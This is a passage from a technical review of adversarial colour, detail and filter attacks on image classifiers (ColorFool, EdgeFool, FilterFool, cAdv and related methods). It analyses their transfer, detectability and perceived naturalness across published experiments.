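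The other part of their explanation, the size of the colour changes, fits the results much better. ColorFool and ColorFool-r both start with very small shifts, increase them with each trial, and stop at the first image that fools the classifier. If AlexNet changes its label once the colours have moved 15 units in Lab, while ResNet50 needs 50, a search against AlexNet will usually stop soon after 15 units, and the resulting image will not change ResNet50's label. The HSV shift can draw any hue on its first trial, so it can easily pass both thresholds.

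If this is right, the gap should be widest when the seen classifier is easy to fool and the unseen one is harder, and the ImageNet results fit this. Of the ColorFool-r images crafted against AlexNet, 10.4% fool ResNet50, compared with 35.9% for the HSV shift. For images crafted against ResNet50 and tested on AlexNet, the rates are 60.8% and 76.9%. The HSV shift's success rate is therefore more than three times ColorFool-r's from AlexNet to ResNet50, but only about 1.3 times in the other direction.

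A later rerun of both attacks supports the same explanation. Agarla and Cavallaro (2024), in *GLoFool*, tested ColorFool and the HSV shift on 1,000 images from a competition on adversarial attacks. Cavallaro is also one of ColorFool's developers. They used four classifiers: ResNet18; Inception-v3, another fairly old convolutional network; ConvNeXt-L, a large and much more accurate one; and DeiT-B, a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They also measured how far the colours had moved, using the distance in Lab:

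$$\Delta E_{76} = \sqrt{(\Delta L)^2 + (\Delta a)^2 + (\Delta b)^2}$$

The hedge that moved by (−4, 6) would score 7.2. In the next table, each transfer figure is an average over the three classifiers the attacker did not use.

| Seen classifier | ColorFool: colour change | HSV shift: colour change | ColorFool: mean transfer | HSV shift: mean transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 27.3 | 35.2 | 8.7% | 19.4% |
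| Inception-v3 | 28.9 | 36.7 | 14.9% | 26.8% |
| DeiT-B | 41.4 | 41.1 | 28.9% | 31.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 43.9 | 40.6 | 36.7% | 36.7% |

When the seen classifier is ResNet18 or Inception-v3, ColorFool changes the colours less than the HSV shift does, and its images transfer much less well. The other two classifiers are harder to fool, so the search runs longer, ColorFool's colour changes become about as large as the HSV shift's, and the transfer gap shrinks to three points or disappears. The region rules apply with all four classifiers, so if the rules were the main obstacle to transfer, the gap should persist.

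ColorFool fooled ConvNeXt-L on 50.7% of the images, but the same images fooled ResNet18 in 52.2% of cases. Both are shares of the whole dataset, so the transfer figures must include images on which the attack had failed. For ColorFool, a failed image is presumably the one from the last trial, with the colours at full strength. A photograph's owner might not want to post such an image, which makes the comparison less useful for predicting what they would achieve. It still suggests that strongly recoloured images transfer well with or without limits on the sensitive regions.

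Colour space could also matter. The HSV shift changes lightness along with colour, as in the hedge pixel example, while ColorFool holds lightness fixed apart from clipping. Classifiers may well use lightness to find edges and textures. The attacks transfer almost equally well when their colour changes are almost equal in size, which suggests that colour space matters less than the size of the shift, but neither paper separates the two effects. Running ColorFool-r at full strength from the first trial, or making the HSV shift's hue changes grow gradually, could separate them.

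The original comparison may also have used an unusually strong version of the HSV shift. The ColorFool paper's description omits Hosseini and Poovendran's widening saturation interval and has the offset drawn between 0 and 1. Such an offset can only make colours more vivid, by half of the full scale on average before clipping. If the code matched that description, the baseline made larger changes than its inventors intended. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Agarla and Cavallaro used the inventors' own code and still found a clear gap for the two easier classifiers.

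Mahmood and colleagues caution that success rates are comparable only if the attackers face the same conditions. The HSV shift and ColorFool share the most important conditions, since both need only the predicted label and neither has a norm limit. But the ColorFool paper states a limit of 1,000 trials for the HSV shift and none for ColorFool, so ColorFool's slightly higher success on seen classifiers could come partly from more attempts.

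### Regions without semantic classes

GLoFool is a newer colour attack that divides the image into regions without identifying what they show, so it treats a face the same way as a curtain. It finds the regions with Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and shifts the colours of each one in a random direction in the a–b plane. The maximum shift grows with every trial. The full attack also applies filters such as contrast and sharpening to the whole image, but Agarla and Cavallaro tested the region step separately.

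With the region step alone, the attack fooled all four models more often than ColorFool did. It succeeded on 93.8% of images against ColorFool's 93.0% for ResNet18, 87.5% against 82.3% for Inception-v3, 86.8% against 75.8% for DeiT-B, and 58.1% against 50.7% for ConvNeXt-L. It also changed the colours less in every case, by 17.2 instead of 27.3 for ResNet18, for example. Average transfer from ResNet18 was similar, at 10.2% against 8.7% (both calculated).

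This comparison does not isolate the effect of the region rules, because the attacks also differ in their masks and in how they draw colours. On its last trial, GLoFool moves a region by 64 units on average, while ColorFool moves a non-sensitive region by about 98 if the draws are uniform (both before clipping). GLoFool also starts with milder draws, which helps to keep its changes small. Still, the result shows that shifting unlabelled regions separately can match ColorFool's success without rules for classes such as sky and vegetation.

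The number of regions seems to matter little once there are enough of them. Agarla and Cavallaro varied the segmentation threshold so that the average number of regions per image ranged from 18 to 52, and the full attack's success rate on each seen classifier changed by little more than one point. They did not test two or three regions, where the effect of dividing the image at all would be easiest to see.

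### Filters and detectors

In the ColorFool experiments, the region rules made the attack at most slightly harder to detect. The detector used colour reduction, median filtering and JPEG compression. When the attacks targeted ResNet50 on the scene photographs, undetectability was 73% for the uniform HSV shift, 72% for ColorFool-r and 75% for the full ColorFool. The paper also gives ColorFool-r's detectability as 27%, which implies an undetectability of 73%, so the full version's advantage is two or three percentage points.

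The norm-bounded attacks did far worse, with undetectability between 1% and 19%. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues attribute the difference to the filters, which remove fine noise but leave broad colour shifts mostly intact. ColorFool-r's shifts are at least as broad, so there is little reason to expect the region rules to help against this type of detector.

They also tested whether a filter restores the original prediction. All three colour attacks kept a success rate above 60% after the most effective filter, across datasets and classifiers. In newer experiments by Agarla and Cavallaro, ColorFool's success rate after filtering was slightly lower than that and clearly lower than the HSV shift's. Of the images crafted against ResNet18, 55.1% from ColorFool and 70.2% from the HSV shift still fooled it after mild JPEG compression. After a median filter, 60.0% and 77.1% still did.

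Agarla and Cavallaro associate this weakness with attacks that increase their changes gradually. If an image has been changed only just enough to get a new label, a filter may be enough to restore the original one. Stopping at that point therefore keeps the colour changes small but makes the image less likely to stay misclassified after filtering or to fool another classifier.

### Trained defences and 32 × 32 pixel images

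The strongest results in the ColorFool paper come from tests on classifiers trained to resist attacks. The target was ResNet110, a 110-layer network, on CIFAR-10. One defended version was trained with Prototype Conformity Loss (PCL), which groups the network's internal representations by class and keeps the groups apart. Another combined PCL with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial images, here made by BIM.

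| Training | BIM | Uniform HSV shift | ColorFool-r | ColorFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 86.7% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| PCL | 56.0% | 89.6% | 100% | 100% |
| PCL and adversarial training | 50.0% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

The defences roughly halved BIM's success but did not reduce the success of any colour attack, and the HSV shift became more successful. The adversarial training used only small bounded noise, which helps explain this result. Hosseini and Poovendran had already found that a network trained on colour-shifted images resists their attack much better, but the ColorFool experiments do not include such a network.

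Both versions are above 99%, so the region rules have no room to make a visible difference. CIFAR-10 is also poorly suited to showing one, because its images are only 32 × 32 pixels, while ColorFool's segmentation model learned from photographs of whole scenes, typically several hundred pixels across. Such networks commonly assign one label to each 8 × 8 block, which would give a CIFAR-10 image only 16 labels. Enlarging the image first would produce more labels but could not restore the missing detail, and the main paper does not describe how the small images were handled.

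The content of the images also limits where the rules apply. The ten classes are six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, so the person rule will rarely apply. The other rules may apply to grass behind a horse, sea around a ship or sky behind an aeroplane, if the model recognises these regions at this image size.

The full ColorFool has a higher success rate than ColorFool-r, by 1.9 points against ResNet50 and 1.7 against ResNet18. On 10,000 images, such differences are unlikely to be sampling error. Restricting the colours cannot easily explain the higher success. Additional colour contrast could explain it, if ColorFool-r shifts the whole image uniformly and ColorFool shifts some patches separately. This could happen even if the masks misidentified what the patches show. The result weakly supports the view that ColorFool-r is simply a uniform shift in Lab.

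### Whether the rules make images look natural

The rules are mainly meant to make the edited images look natural. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues write that ColorFool's images look natural and that those from ColorFool-r and the HSV shift have unrealistic colours. They support this with NIMA scores and a few example images. The examples illustrate what the rules are for, but readers cannot tell how typical these images are of the thousands in the experiments.

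NIMA scores provide no evidence that the region rules improve the images. On the scene photographs, with ResNet50 as the target, the mean score is 5.24 for ColorFool-r, which omits the rules, 5.22 for ColorFool, and 5.02 for the unaltered photographs. Across the three datasets and three classifiers, ColorFool-r scores higher than ColorFool in five cases and ties with it in the other four. The difference is never more than 0.02 on the ten-point scale. Either the rules do not improve the images or NIMA cannot detect the improvement. The second possibility is quite likely, because NIMA was trained to predict contest ratings, not to detect unnatural colors such as green skin.

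NIMA does separate ColorFool from other attacks on ImageNet, where ColorFool scores about 5.24 and the HSV shift about 4.80, but image size may explain much of the difference. DeepFool, a norm-bounded attack that looks for the smallest change in the $L_2$ norm that will alter the label, scores only 4.93, while the unaltered photographs score 5.23. The paper calls DeepFool's changes unnoticeable, so they should hardly lower the score by 0.30 points, but shrinking a photograph to the classifier's input size might. ColorFool and ColorFool-r both keep the original dimensions, which the paper presents as an advantage over the other attacks.

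The CIFAR-10 scores fit this explanation. The images in that dataset are all the same small size. When ResNet50 is the target, DeepFool scores 4.88, compared with 4.91 for the unaltered images. The HSV shift scores 5.01, close to ColorFool's 5.04.

Measures that compare an image with its original give mixed results. In Agarla and Cavallaro's experiments on ResNet18, ColorFool changed the colours less than the HSV shift did, but it scored worse on HaarPSI (0.59 against 0.64), a similarity measure that correlates well with human ratings. ColorFool also had the worse HaarPSI score on the other three classifiers. HaarPSI compares local structure, so new edges at mask boundaries could lower ColorFool's score, although nobody has tested this. Neither measure depends on whether a colour looks natural on a face or a lawn.

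The main ColorFool paper reports no study with human judges. Zhao and colleagues later described the acceptability of ColorFool's images as low, but their criticism applies to the whole method and does not show whether the images would look better or worse without the region rules.

The rules may still be worth keeping, because they reduce transfer by only about one point and success on a seen classifier by up to three. An owner who wants to post a family photograph would surely accept that in exchange for normal skin colours. The average scores may also hide a real benefit, because they include photographs with no sensitive regions, such as empty rooms, which dilute any improvement in portraits and landscapes. A fair test would use both versions to alter photographs that contain people, plants, water or sky, and ask people which results they would be willing to share. It should also match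 the strength of the colour changes, since people might otherwise prefer a version only because it stopped earlier.

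## EdgeFool and FilterFool: changing image detail without a semantic mask

EdgeFool changes the fine detail of a photograph without using semantic segmentation, so it treats fur, brickwork and wrinkled skin alike. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues presented it at a signal-processing conference in 2020. Like ColorFool, it has no norm limit and is meant to produce natural-looking images. ColorFool does this by limiting colour changes on faces, plants, water and sky, whereas EdgeFool leaves colours alone and imitates an ordinary detail-enhancement filter, which makes a picture look crisper.

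### How EdgeFool strengthens detail

EdgeFool treats an image as the sum of a smoothed image and a detail layer. A filter produces the smoothed image by flattening small variations while keeping large, sharp changes. In a photograph of a brick house against the sky, the roofline stays in the smoothed image and the grain of the bricks goes into the detail layer. Despite its name, EdgeFool therefore mostly strengthens texture rather than the outlines of objects.

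A small convolutional network learns to imitate the smoothing filter. Subtracting its output from the original gives the detail layer. EdgeFool then converts to Lab, strengthens the detail in the lightness channel, L, and copies the two colour channels, a and b, from the original. Let $s$ be a pixel's lightness in the smoothed image and $d$ its lightness in the detail layer. The new lightness is

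$$L' = \Big(100\,f\big(\tfrac{s-56}{100},\,1\big) + 56\Big) + 100\,f\big(\tfrac{d}{100},\,15\big), \qquad f(u,v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-uv}} - \frac{1}{2}$$

The function $f$ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and levels off at both ends. The second number in each bracket sets the steepness.

If a pixel has a lightness of 58 and the smoothed image has 56 there, the detail is 2. The first term is 56, because $f(0, 1) = 0$. The second term is 7.4, which is 100 times $f(0.02, 15) = 1/(1+e^{-0.3}) - 0.5 \approx 0.074$. The new lightness is 63.4, and the barely visible detail is nearly four times as strong. A neighbouring pixel 2 units darker than the smoothed image ends up at 48.6.

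Larger details grow by a smaller factor. A detail of 10 becomes 31.8 and a detail of 20 becomes 45.3, and no enhanced detail can exceed 50. With the same smoothed lightness of 56, a detail of 20 would bring the pixel to 101.3, which is brighter than white, so the program has to clip it. Clipping can also alter colours slightly, even though a and b are fixed.

The example uses a smoothed lightness of 56 because the printed formula gives odd results for other values. It turns a smoothed lightness of 80 into 62 and one of 20 into 47, which would make most photographs look grey and flat. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues describe no such effect, so their code may rescale the sigmoid in a way the formula omits. If it rescaled the sigmoid so that an input of 50 gave an output of 50, for example, a smoothed lightness of 80 would stay at about 80 and the strengthened detail would hardly change.

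On a plain wall, the detail layer is close to zero, so EdgeFool changes very little. On a face, it strengthens pores, stubble and wrinkles. ColorFool, by contrast, leaves people unchanged and can give the wall any colour.

### Steering the detail towards a wrong label

The steps so far describe an ordinary filter. The attack comes from training the network on two goals at once. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

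$$\mathcal{L} = 10\,\lVert I_s - I_g \rVert^2 + \Big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i\Big)$$

$I_s$ is the network's smoothed image and $I_g$ is the smoothing filter's output. The $z$ values are the classifier's raw scores for the altered image, and $y$ is the label it gave the original. Suppose the classifier labelled the original photograph terrier, and it scores the altered image at 9 for terrier, 7 for spaniel and lower for everything else. The second part is then 9 − 7 = 2. If that part is negative, the label has changed.

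The network can lower the second part by making small smoothing errors. If it outputs 55 instead of 56 for the pixel above, the detail becomes 3 instead of 2, and the final lightness rises by about three more units. The sigmoid turns small errors in the smoothed image into larger changes in the final one, and training finds the errors that confuse the classifier most.

Training stops when the label has changed and the smoothing error has fallen below 0.0005. As printed, the formula sums the error over all 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 colour image, so this threshold would allow a typical error of less than a fiftieth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. An average over the pixels is more plausible and would allow about 6 steps, assuming pixel values between 0 and 1. Since the stopping rule refers to the label of one image, the attacker apparently trains the network again for each photograph.

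EdgeFool is a white-box attack on the seen classifier because its training needs the classifier's gradients. It works on 224 × 224 pixel copies of the photographs.

### Success and detection

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues report that EdgeFool changed ResNet50's prediction on more than 99% of images, against 93% for the uniform HSV shift. When they tested the same images on AlexNet, the rates were 52% for EdgeFool and 71% for the HSV shift. They do not name the dataset, but both HSV figures match those in the ColorFool paper for Private-Places365, not those for ImageNet.

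The claim that EdgeFool's images look better than those from the HSV shift is based on a few printed examples. The researchers left a formal study of how people judge the images for future work.

A detector that uses a median filter, which smooths away some of the strengthened detail, also catches EdgeFool more easily than the HSV shift. The table gives the share of images that the detector flagged, with its threshold set to flag 5% of clean images.

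| Dataset | Median filter | Attack | ResNet50 | ResNet18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-Places365 | 2 × 2 | EdgeFool | 28% | 27% | 21% |
| | | Uniform HSV shift | 14% | 11% | 8% |
| | 3 × 3 | EdgeFool | 19% | 25% | 14% |
| | | Uniform HSV shift | 12% | 13% | 5% |
| ImageNet | 2 × 2 | EdgeFool | 32% | 27% | 21% |
| | | Uniform HSV shift | 14% | 9% | 7% |
| | 3 × 3 | EdgeFool | 13% | 13% | 12% |
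| | | Uniform HSV shift | 9% | 7% | 5% |

The EdgeFool paper describes the attack as less detectable than the norm-bounded ones. This is true for most of them, but with the 3 × 3 filter, SparseFool, which makes large changes to a few pixels, has a lower detection rate than EdgeFool in all six combinations of dataset and classifier.

If the detector reduces the number of colour levels instead, it flags at most 6% of EdgeFool's images and often 1% or fewer. The 6% occurs only once, and all the other rates are below the 5% rate for clean photographs. This is probably because training often continues after the label has changed, until the smoothing is accurate enough. The extra training can push the image well past the point where a small disturbance would restore the old label.

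### Comparing EdgeFool with ColorFool

*Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* reports both attacks on the same 3,000 ImageNet photographs. On the seen classifier, EdgeFool succeeded on 98.1% of images for ResNet50, 98.9% for ResNet18 and 99.5% for AlexNet. That is about six points more than ColorFool against the two ResNets and the same against AlexNet. The transfer rates were:

| Seen classifier | Unseen classifier | EdgeFool | ColorFool |
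|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ResNet18 | 35.7% | 34.6% |
| ResNet50 | AlexNet | 51.2% | 59.2% |
| ResNet18 | ResNet50 | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| ResNet18 | AlexNet | 51.0% | 54.1% |
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 27.2% | 11.4% |
| AlexNet | ResNet18 | 33.3% | 14.7% |
| Mean (calculated) | | 37.7% | 32.7% |

The five-point gap between EdgeFool and ColorFool comes entirely from the images crafted against AlexNet, so it doesn't show that an attack does better without region masks. Across the other four pairings, EdgeFool averages 41.4% and ColorFool 42.6%. ColorFool tends to stop early against a classifier as easy to fool as AlexNet, whereas EdgeFool has to come close to its filter's full strength against any classifier.

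The attacks also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of masking. One follows gradients to change lightness, while the other tries random colour changes, and they use different stopping conditions and image sizes. ColorFool-r, the version without region rules, averaged 33.8% on these photographs in the ColorFool experiments, so dropping the rules would not close the gap either.

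Much of EdgeFool's transfer to other classifiers may not depend on the adversarial training. The same paper also reports results for ordinary filters applied to the photographs without any attack. The detail filter that EdgeFool imitates changed ResNet50's prediction on 29% of images. EdgeFool's images fooled ResNet50 about as often, at 27.8% and 27.2%, when the attacker had trained against one of the other two classifiers. A stronger, linear version of detail enhancement reached 51%, although the processing is probably easy to see at that strength.

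ColorFool withstands filtering better than EdgeFool. After the most damaging median filter, 39.7% of EdgeFool's images still fooled ResNet50, compared with 54.6% of ColorFool's and 65.2% of the uniform HSV shift's. The ColorFool paper reported a lowest rate above 60% for its own attack. Since filters leave broad colour shifts mostly intact, this difference probably comes from what the attacks change.

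### FilterFool and the 11 label groups

The same paper introduces FilterFool, a successor to EdgeFool that can imitate several filters: two kinds of detail enhancement, a log transformation that brightens dark areas, and gamma correction, which brightens or darkens the whole picture. Its network directly outputs the change to add to the image instead of smoothing the image, and training keeps this change close to the one the chosen filter would make.

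FilterFool uses no segmentation either. The "semantic" in the paper's title refers to the 11 groups of labels mentioned earlier, such as dogs, birds, devices and vehicles. An attack counts as a semantic success only if the new label belongs to a different group. The adversarial part of the loss is

$$\sum_{i \in G} \max(z_i, 0) \;-\; \max_{j \notin G} z_j$$

where $G$ is the group of the original label. Suppose a photograph of a terrier scores 9 for terrier, 7 for spaniel, 4 for tabby cat and −2 for lorry. EdgeFool's adversarial loss is 9 − 7 = 2, and swapping the scores of the two dogs would bring it down to −2. FilterFool's is (9 + 7) − 4 = 12, and the swap would leave it at 12. Training has to push down every dog breed with a positive score and raise something that is not a dog. The cat would do, because dogs and other mammals are separate groups.

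The stricter measure greatly reduces the older attacks' success on the seen classifier:

| Attack on ResNet50 | Any change of label | Change of group |
|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 40.0% |
| EdgeFool | 98.1% | 37.4% |
| Uniform HSV shift | 89.0% | 40.6% |
| BIM | 100% | 40.5% |
| FilterFool (nonlinear detail) | 100% | 100% |

More than half of ColorFool's successes are therefore errors within a group. Of the 390 dog photographs in the test set, ColorFool changed the label to another breed in 317 and EdgeFool in 351. If the wrong labels were random, only about 13% would be other breeds. Either attack would do little to prevent software from detecting that someone owns a dog.

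FilterFool's 100% is less impressive because FilterFool is the only attack in the table whose loss rewards a label from another group. A variant of BIM that aims for the classifier's least likely label reached 96.9% without using the groups. But it transferred poorly, leading an unseen classifier to choose a label from another group in about 9% of cases on average, compared with about 22% for FilterFool with nonlinear detail enhancement (both calculated).

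EdgeFool's lead over ColorFool also disappears under this measure, as both have an average transfer of 18.2%. So EdgeFool's additional successes on unseen classifiers came from confusion between similar labels, which makes sense if fine texture mainly helps a classifier tell one breed or one type of bottle from another.

A website might also use more than the top label. ResNet50 had the correct label among its five best guesses for 90.6% of the original photographs. That share fell to 87.2% after ColorFool, 84.0% after EdgeFool, and only 2.6% after FilterFool with nonlinear detail enhancement. For the privacy uses that motivated some of this research, leaving the correct label among the top five is a much more serious weakness in ColorFool than a transfer rate a few percentage points lower.

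### What 33 people were asked

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FilterFool on people. They scored its images by structural similarity, which measures how well local patterns match, to the ordinary filter's output. For each of four filters, they divided the images into low, middle and high groups and drew five at random from each, giving 15 per filter. They then showed 33 people the original with its FilterFool and ordinary filtered versions for seven seconds and asked, "Are there any differences between these two filtered images?"

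People saw no difference in 83.41% of the answers (standard deviation 9.83 points). This is decent evidence that FilterFool imitates its filters well. The selection included images with relatively low similarity, not just the best matches. The other 17% of answers are harder to interpret because the description mentions no control pairs of identical images. Some people may have answered "yes" only because the question made them look for a difference.

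However, the study did not measure whether participants found the pictures natural or would share them. If the ordinary filter made a face look harsh, a perfect imitation would look equally harsh and still score well. The result supports a narrower kind of stealth, in which viewers can see that a photograph has been processed but cannot tell an attack from ordinary editing. The study also used fairly mild filter settings, so the result may not hold for stronger filters, which transferred better.

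This study included neither ColorFool nor EdgeFool, so it cannot show whether people prefer changes in detail to changes in colour, or whether either kind of change looks better with masks.

### A single filter for every image

The more recent *Almost for Free* (Warnecke and Rieck, 2026) uses no mask and adds the output of a small convolutional filter to the image. At each pixel, the filter computes a weighted sum of the surrounding 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 pixels. An attack with one 3 × 3 filter for each colour channel has only 27 weights. The attacker learns the weights once, using a classifier's gradients and between 100 and 3,000 training photographs, and can then apply the same filter to any picture in a single step.

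Warnecke and Rieck first tried the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector that measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. They subtracted the detected edges from the image and compared this attack with random noise of the same overall size. The noise was more successful against VGG-13, equally successful against ResNet50 and slightly less successful against Inception-v3. So concentrating the change on edges gave no clear advantage, although the noise had to alter every pixel.

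Learning the weights raised the success rate on VGG-13 from 27% to 56% with only 100 training photographs. The filters also transferred well to other models. One trained on VGG-13 was about as effective against ResNet50 as a filter trained on ResNet50 itself, while one trained on Inception-v3 was 69% as effective.

Their evidence that the changes go unnoticed is weak. They chose the strength of the change by inspecting the results themselves, settling on a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels. That is a root-mean-square change of 25.5 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, and they acknowledge visible blurring in places. At 30 decibels, or about 8 steps, they found the changes imperceptible, but ResNet50's filter was only half as effective as the other classifiers' own filters.

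At that weaker setting, a 5 × 5 filter made ResNet50 label 39.1% of the successful images "window screen". The filter may be adding a faint mesh-like texture to the images. The preprint looks unfinished. It gives success rates for the 3 × 3 filters of 30% to 80% in the abstract but 45% to 94% in the introduction, and the letters X and Y appear in place of two results.

### Detail and edges inside a mask

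Nobody appears to have published a test of detail enhancement restricted by a semantic mask, though it would be easy to run. An attacker could make an EdgeFool image, use a person mask to restore the original face, and check whether the classifier still mislabels the image. Comparing success rates and people's opinions of the images before and after the face is restored would isolate the effect of the mask.

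Some attacks limit changes by texture or by how much a part of the picture stands out, neither of which requires identifying what the picture shows. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett and Graves, 2020) permits smaller changes in smooth areas, where people notice them more easily. *Season* (2026) uses a mask based on saliency, an estimate of which parts of an image matter most, to direct fine-grained changes at background textures. Such a mask can separate a dog from the grass behind it without identifying either.

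The closest test with semantic masks was on object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they find. In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) took object outlines from segmentation masks and changed the pixels along them. They first added noise outside, inside and on the outline of objects in 500 images and measured how much each area contributed to fooling nine detectors. On a scale where 100% is the most effective area in an image, the averages across the detectors were 9.9% outside the object, 20.5% inside and 23.6% on the outline (calculated). The outline scored highest for every detector, but for one of them it was only 0.3 points above the inside.

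Zhang and colleagues changed no more than 5% of an object's pixels. DETR, a transformer-based detector, found 99.6% of people in the unaltered photographs. Noise along the outline cut this to 25.3%, while changing the same number of pixels in a square patch left it at 94.5%. An attack that chose scattered pixels without any segmentation reached 21.8%, slightly better than the fixed outline. The rate fell to 5.2% only when they let the attack choose pixels around the outline, so the mask was a good starting point for the search but not enough on its own.

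These results do not apply directly to EdgeFool, which attacks classifiers. Unlike a detector, a classifier does not have to find where an object ends. The outline attack also replaces pixels with arbitrary colours, which can be very conspicuous, whereas EdgeFool strengthens detail that is already there.

Masks can also direct changes towards people, whom ColorFool leaves untouched. The attack in *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation* (2021) puts adversarial textures only on clothing, where unusual patterns are plausible. The textures are meant to look like a new design. The attack targets networks that segment people, so it does not show how well such textures would fool a classifier.

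*Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023) directly tests adding a mask to an attack on classifiers, though the attack doesn't enhance detail. It alters images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Using a mask to limit where the image could change improved the results on FID, an automatic measure of how closely a set of images resembles a reference set, but the attack's success rate fell by a large margin. The researchers suggest that the success rate fell because classifiers rely on the background as well as the main object. They also found that masks with hard edges tended to produce blocky artefacts, and soft ones did so less.

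## cAdv and SCA: letting the permitted colour change vary by region

ColorFool has only four sensitive classes, so a banana can turn blue while a person's coat must keep its exact colour. Two other attacks don't use this fixed list. cAdv uses a network trained to colour greyscale photographs, and is designed to preserve the colours that are easy for this network to predict. SCA, a segmentation-based adversarial colour attack, changes each region's colours by a different amount.

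### Repainting a greyscale photograph

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad and colleagues, 2019) introduces cAdv and a second attack, which alters texture. cAdv uses a colourisation network that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues designed in *Real-Time User-Guided Image Colorization with Learned Deep Priors* (2017) so that people could colour an old photograph by clicking on a few points and choosing a colour for each.

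The network takes three inputs: the lightness channel L, the a and b values at the chosen points (the hints), and a grid of zeros and ones that marks where the hints are. Without this grid, the network could not distinguish a grey hint, whose a and b values are both zero, from a point with no hint. The network outputs a and b values for every pixel, which the program combines with the original lightness.

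Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with the colour removed. They gave it the average colour of a few small patches as hints and had it restore the rest. The network learned to spread each hint across the surface it belongs to, and to fill in typical colours where there is no hint nearby.

The network can still produce strange colours. When the researchers placed three green hints on an actor's face, it coloured the whole face green. It may not follow hints exactly, either. Even when it was given the true colour of every pixel, its output differed from the original by about 3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale (calculated from the reported signal-to-noise ratio). Hints can also spread too far, as when the colour of a pair of jeans leaked into the background.

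### From hints to an adversarial image

cAdv starts with hints from the photograph's own colours, so the first repainted image should look much like the original. The attacker then adjusts the hints until the classifier changes its label. Let $C$ be the colourisation network, $F$ the classifier, $x_L$ the lightness channel, $h$ the hints and $m$ the grid that marks them. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{h,\,m}\; J\big(F(C(x_L, h, m))\big)$$

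where $J$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Each step needs gradients that run back through the classifier and the colourisation network to the hints, so cAdv is a white-box attack on the seen classifier.

Bhattad and colleagues settled on 50 hints. More hints keep the picture closer to its original colours but leave the attacker less room to change them. With very few, the network determines most of the colours. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on greyscale photographs, more hints made the restored colours more accurate. Hints placed where the current colours were furthest from the true ones usually helped more than hints at random points.

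### Entropy as a measure of tolerance

cAdv places its hints according to how uncertain the network is about each colour. Besides the finished picture, the network outputs a probability for each of 313 colours at every pixel. These colours are squares, 10 units wide, on the a–b plane of Lab. Zhang and colleagues added this output so that their program could suggest likely colours to users. Entropy turns the probabilities into a single measure of uncertainty:

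$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{313} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of colour $i$, and a colour with zero probability adds nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 bits if one colour has all the probability, and about 8.3 bits if all 313 are equally likely.

cAdv first divides the photograph into 8 clusters by the a and b values of its pixels. It then averages the entropy over each cluster and puts its hints in the clusters with the lowest averages. The reasoning is that if an object's colour is easy to predict from a greyscale picture, people will probably notice when that colour is wrong.

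Suppose an image has two clusters, a lawn and a front door. For the lawn, the network gives one green a probability of 0.97 and three other colours 0.01 each. The green contributes 0.97 × 0.044 bits and the other colours contribute 0.01 × 6.64 bits each, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. For the door, the network gives four colours a probability of 0.25 each, so the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. cAdv would put its hints on the lawn to keep it green, and let the door's colour change.

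Real entropies are higher than this, because the training data spread each true colour over the ten nearest squares. If the true colour is in the middle of a square, even a network that reproduced its training data perfectly would give an entropy of about 1.9 bits. The increase matters little, since cAdv only needs to rank the clusters.

A bigger weakness is that entropy ignores how different the likely colours are. A door that is equally likely to be red, blue, white or green has an entropy of 2 bits, and so does a lawn that is equally likely to be any of four similar shades of green. But people would object to a purple lawn much sooner than to a purple door. Grouping similar colours before calculating the entropy would reduce this problem.

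### When two objects share a colour

The clusters are groups of similar colours, not named objects. The grouping ignores lightness, so a pale green and a dark green can end up in the same cluster. A cluster can also consist of several separate areas.

This causes trouble if a green car parked on a lawn falls into the same cluster as the lawn. Suppose the average entropy is 1 bit for the lawn and 4 bits for the car. If the lawn makes up 90% of the cluster, the cluster's average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 bits. cAdv will probably try to preserve the whole cluster's colour, including the car's paint, which could plausibly be any colour. In a close-up where the car makes up 80%, the average is 3.4 bits, and the lawn may lose its protection. A face in front of a beige wall could lose its protection in the same way.

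Conversely, an object with several colours may fall into several clusters. cAdv might then preserve the green leaves of a flowering shrub and let the flowers change colour, which is often what a viewer would want.

Even a preserved cluster is only loosely protected. A hint mainly affects the surface around it, so the car can still change colour if all the hints in the shared cluster are on the lawn. The attacker also adjusts the hints during the attack.

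cAdv does avoid ColorFool's tendency to push autumn leaves towards green. If the colourisation network predicts green for a red maple with high confidence, cAdv will treat the leaves as a region to preserve, but the hints it places there are red, taken from the photograph. A confident wrong prediction therefore helps to keep the true colour.

A network can still be uncertain about an object's colour when people would not accept a change. British postboxes are red, but a network that has seen few of them may treat one as a metal box of no particular colour. cAdv could then turn it blue, which most people in Britain would notice.

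### What 598 people preferred

Bhattad and colleagues asked 598 online workers to choose the more realistic image from pairs of an adversarial image and its original. The preference score is the share of choices that went to the adversarial image. A score of 0.5 would mean that people could not tell which was which. The researchers also varied the number of clusters from which the hints came, starting with the lowest entropy:

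| Clusters with hints | Preference score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.427 |
| 2 | 0.437 |
| 4 | 0.473 |
| 8 | 0.476 |

These scores are high for an attack with no limit on colour changes. Most of the improvement came between two and four clusters, and going from four to eight added almost nothing.

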